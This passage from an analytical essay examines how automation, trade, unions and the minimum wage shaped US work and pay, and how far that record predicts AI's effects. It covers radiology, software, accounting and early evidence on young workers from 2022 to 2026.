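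Cass is more persuasive about the earlier period. Between 1947 and 1972, output per hour across the economy doubled, so half as many workers could have produced the same output. Yet the same share of the population had jobs in 1972 as in 1947, and men's median income had risen by 86 percent after inflation. Rapid productivity growth can therefore coincide with plentiful work and rising pay, at least when new tasks appear as fast as old ones are displaced.

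### Trade, unions and the minimum wage

Imports certainly destroyed some of the jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* that competition from China eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. US manufacturing lost nearly five million jobs between 2000 and 2018, so Chinese competition would account for no more than about half of the decline even if every job in that estimate had been in a factory.

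Trade is a weaker explanation for what happened in offices, because most office work could not move abroad until computers had replaced paper records with digital files. Offshoring is also hard to separate from automation, and Acemoglu and Restrepo say their measure of lost tasks includes some of both.

The minimum wage mattered most at the bottom of the pay scale. The US federal minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by nearly half. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) found that the fall in its real value explained a substantial part of the increase in wage inequality between 1979 and 1988, especially among women, and that the decline of unions also contributed. The timing favours this explanation over computers for the 1980s, because most people did not yet have a computer at work. But the minimum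 wage cannot explain why machinists and bookkeepers, who earned well above it, became a smaller part of the workforce.

The effects of union decline are harder to separate from those of automation. When unions lose members, employers can pay less, and both wages and the labour share fall, just as they would if machines had taken over more tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this and concluded that neither weaker unions nor growing market power explained their results. But their check compares groups and industries, so it would miss a general loss of bargaining power that held down pay everywhere, including in workplaces that never had a union.

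The shares of a change attributed to different causes do not have to add up to 100 percent, so the 50 to 70 percent that they attribute to automation does not limit everything else to 30 to 50 percent. Suppose a factory's clerks take a pay cut of $4 an hour because new software makes them easier to replace and they have no union. The employer would have had no reason to cut their pay without the software, and the clerks could have prevented the cut if they had a union. One study could therefore correctly attribute the whole $4 to the software, while another could correctly attribute it to the lack of a union.

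Comparing countries helps to separate the effects of computers from those of institutions. Employment moved away from middle-paid occupations in all 16 western European countries that Goos, Manning and Salomons studied, although unions and minimum wages differed greatly among them. But pay inequality rose far less in some of these countries, such as France, than in the United States. Computers therefore explain the loss of middle-paid jobs better than they explain how badly American wages did afterwards.

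## How far the record applies to AI

Machines took over many tasks from American workers between 1980 and 2016, yet the number of jobs in the country grew greatly. Many people infer from such history that AI will not end work either. This inference relies on four things being as true of AI as they were of many earlier machines: people keep some of the tasks in each job, new tasks appear that people do better, lower prices lead customers to buy more, and change is slow enough for workers to adjust.

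Even if all four hold, the conclusion is modest. Young women's employment hardly changed in cities that switched to automatic telephone exchanges, but operators there still lost their jobs.

### Learning from examples instead of rules

Earlier computers could do a task only if a programmer could write down its rules, so the routine-task theory held that they could not do nonroutine work. AI systems learn from examples instead. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe a diagnostic program that uses ten measurements and so can never discover that an eleventh also matters. A modern machine-learning system can find the eleventh in the data, even if nobody knew it mattered.

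The AI systems of late 2026 do a great deal of nonroutine work, such as drafting legal arguments, suggesting diagnoses and writing software. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Autor, Levy and Murnane classed legal writing and diagnosis as tasks where computers make people more productive, so their division of tasks is now a poor guide to what machines can do.

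Most of the long record also comes from machines for physical work. Patents related to mental tasks made up roughly 8 percent of the total in 1850 and only about 36 percent in 2010, according to NBER.

### Whether people will keep part of each job

In the past, machines usually took over only part of a job, which is why so few of the occupations Bessen traced disappeared.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do better within five or perhaps ten years. A decade later the United States has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* The products can spot possible tumours and flag urgent scans, but radiologists also check the images against the patient's history,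 discuss the results and sign the report. The shortage does not show that AI created work for them, since an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

AI could break this pattern by doing more of each job, leaving workers few other tasks to move to, as the automatic telephone switch did to local operators. A system that can read a scan, look up the patient's history and write the report is more like that switch than like a program that only flags tumours.

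The economist William Kerr argues, in a comment published with Liu and colleagues' study of patents and occupations, that the last task left to people can be the most profitable one to automate. If a warehouse's only remaining worker costs $50,000 a year, and its owner spends another $100,000 on lighting and wide aisles for that worker, a machine that does the worker's task saves $150,000 a year. Kerr visited a heavily automated warehouse several storeys high, where workers could not easily reach most of the shelves.

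### Whether new tasks will go to people

New work has appeared throughout the record, and Autor and Thompson expect AI to create demand for new expertise too.

Nobody can yet list most of these jobs, but that is only weak evidence that they won't appear. Kerr notes that in the mid-2000s a well-informed person might have guessed that people would use smartphones for payments and navigation, but hardly anyone would have predicted that ride-hailing would be their largest effect on the workforce.

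It is less clear that people will keep the new tasks. In the past, a new task could stay with people for decades, because a computer could not take it over until someone understood it well enough to write rules for it. A machine that learns from examples may need only a record of people doing the task. In chess, teams of people and programs briefly beat either alone, but the programs soon improved so much that human partners were no help. AI tools have helped inexperienced customer service agents improve faster, but Autor and Thompson think this may be a stage on the way to full automation, as it was in chess.

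### Whether lower prices will create enough demand

Nineteenth-century cotton is the best example of consumption growing faster than output per worker. Software is an early test of whether the same will happen with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that the number of software developers will grow by 15.8 percent, or 267,700 jobs. If AI doubled each developer's output by 2034, demand for software would have to rise by about 130 percent for that projection to come true.

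The early signs are less encouraging. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's value added has risen. Output per worker has therefore grown faster than output. Two years is a short time, though, and demand may catch up as firms find new uses for cheap software.

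Prices also have to fall before customers have a reason to buy more. Genre and Parpais, in a report for the Banque de France, describe a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, which expected AI to raise their productivity over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately. But the firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, the savings will go to owners or to the remaining staff, whose spending may not create work for the people who lost it. Competition could still force prices down, as it did for the hypothetical invoice firm.

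### Whether workers will have time to adjust

AT&T took decades to replace its local operators, partly because it needed so much new equipment. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. By early 2026, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

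A firm can use AI without reorganising work around it. It counts as a user if its staff occasionally draft emails with a chatbot, and the French firms used AI mainly in support functions. Genre and Parpais think the main difficulty now is turning AI into lasting improvements in how firms are organised, a difficulty that also delayed AT&T. But some of that reorganisation involves writing software to connect a firm's systems, and AI can now do much of this.

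The record also contains fast changes that went badly. Factories quickly wiped out English handloom weavers' workshops after 1815. Autor and Thompson note that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising during the Industrial Revolution, which is longer than most people's working lives.

### A projected reversal of who gains

Liu and colleagues project that over the next ten years AI will partly reverse the long trend in favour of better-educated, better-paid and more female occupations.

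One study assumes that AI can do any mental task that requires less than a year of training, affects tasks that require one to five years half as strongly, and leaves the rest to people. By this measure, about a third of all tasks are exposed to AI. The study also assumes that AI becomes 14 percent cheaper each year, as computers did between 1984 and 2015, so its price falls by 78 percent in a decade.

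The table shows how much faster or slower demand for labour grows in one group than in another. The last column uses task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (2024) instead of the assumptions about training. These ratings measure how much language models could speed up each task.

| Groups compared | Main projection (percentage points a year) | With the task ratings (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
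| Most educated occupations, compared with least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| Managers, compared with middle-skill jobs | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales and professional jobs, compared with middle-skill jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerical and technical jobs, compared with middle-skill jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Most female occupations, compared with most male | −0.53 | −0.56 |

The projected changes are modest. Even the gap for clerical and technical jobs is only about 8 percent over a decade in the main projection. Demand falls most in occupations that need an average amount of education, so the projection does not simply reverse the old pattern.

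The projected direction depends on AI being unable to do physical work or tasks that need long experience. If AI becomes able to do the work of a lawyer with 20 years' practice, the best-paid occupations will lose more than the table shows. If it makes robots much better at cleaning and building, the occupations that gain in the projection could lose as well. The model also leaves out new tasks, and it projects only relative demand, so a group could gain relative to others while losing jobs. A narrower wage gap might not make incomes more equal, because the profits from AI may go to a few owners.

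*The atomic structure of work* (2026) supports the projection on pay and education but not on sex. It ranks groups of occupations on a scale from physical work to work with language, which is highly exposed to language models. Median earnings rise from about $34,000 at the physical end to $80,000 at the language end, but the groups with the most women are mostly in the middle of the scale.

### Junior programmers and senior doctors

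Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of AI on an occupation's pay will depend on whether it takes over the harder or the easier tasks. In software engineering, the same tool can do both. AI that writes basic code relieves senior engineers of a routine task and leaves them more time to design systems, but it takes over the most expert part of a junior engineer's job. They therefore expect senior engineers' pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall, while the number of entry-level jobs may grow because people without deep technical skills can now do them.

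In medicine, AI could make diagnosis less scarce and reduce doctors' pay. Nurse practitioners might then take on work that only doctors do now and earn more, if licensing rules let them. Patients in places with few specialists would benefit too.

This reasoning applies as long as people still do some tasks that need expertise. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which machines do everything better and more cheaply, so that labour has no scarcity value. The record is little guide to that future, because in every earlier episode the displaced workers could still do many things that machines could not. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

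### Accounting vacancies before chatbots

AI was already affecting accountants before generative AI became common. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study of 76 million job advertisements from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023. For each specialist hired to combine AI with accounting, a company posted about five fewer advertisements requiring accounting skills, including about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditors and tax specialists.

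Companies that used more AI in accounting also filed their annual reports about five days sooner and spent roughly $425,000 less on audits, without correcting their accounts more often. These savings make it more plausible that AI did some of the work. But a company might hire an AI specialist as part of a wider reorganisation that also sends bookkeeping to an outside firm, so both AI and outsourcing would reduce its job advertisements. On the other hand, lower audit bills could mean less work at accounting firms, which a count of the companies' own vacancies would miss.

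Jobs combining AI and accounting made up less than 3 percent of the advertisements in each field of accounting, so the total effect was still small.

### Young workers since 2022

The largest recent study of young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the American payroll company ADP. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same group of firms. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others.

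For every 100 young workers they had at the start, exposed occupations ended with 89 and less exposed ones with 110, a shortfall of 19 percent. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent.

Firms mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. This is closer to what happened in the German factories, where robots mostly kept young people from entering factory work, than in the telephone exchanges, where existing operators lost their jobs. The age pattern arises partly because everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years, so a cut in hiring shows up there long before it shows up among people in their forties.

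Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed jobs were already following different paths around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. It also shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. That could mean employers want fewer graduates for some other reason, or that AI does the kind of work graduates do.

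Two findings support AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to explain all of it. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

So far the results do not fit Autor and Thompson's prediction that junior engineers would see lower pay and possibly more jobs. In the ADP data, young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell, while their base pay changed little. The mismatch may arise because the data cover many occupations besides software, or because pay adjusts more slowly than hiring. But it would also arise if employers needed only a limited amount of junior work, which is also the most likely reason accounting clerks lost jobs.

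### France, Canada and the class of 2026

Evidence from other countries is more mixed. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Lower turnover can therefore make it harder for a young person to get a job even when the number of jobs is steady.

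The Bank of Canada also found that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because unemployed people have had more trouble finding jobs there. People lost or left jobs at about the same rate whatever their occupation's exposure. Part of the rise may be unrelated to generative AI, which was not in common use until late 2022.

Canadian employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations both more and less exposed to AI, according to *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

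Americans who finished college in 2026 do not seem to have had unusual trouble finding work that summer. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to compare unemployment in June, July and August with earlier summers. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

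This may be consistent with the ADP results. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and takes one in a shop is still employed, as was a young woman who became a waitress after her city switched to dial telephones. Unemployment figures would not show the difference in pay.
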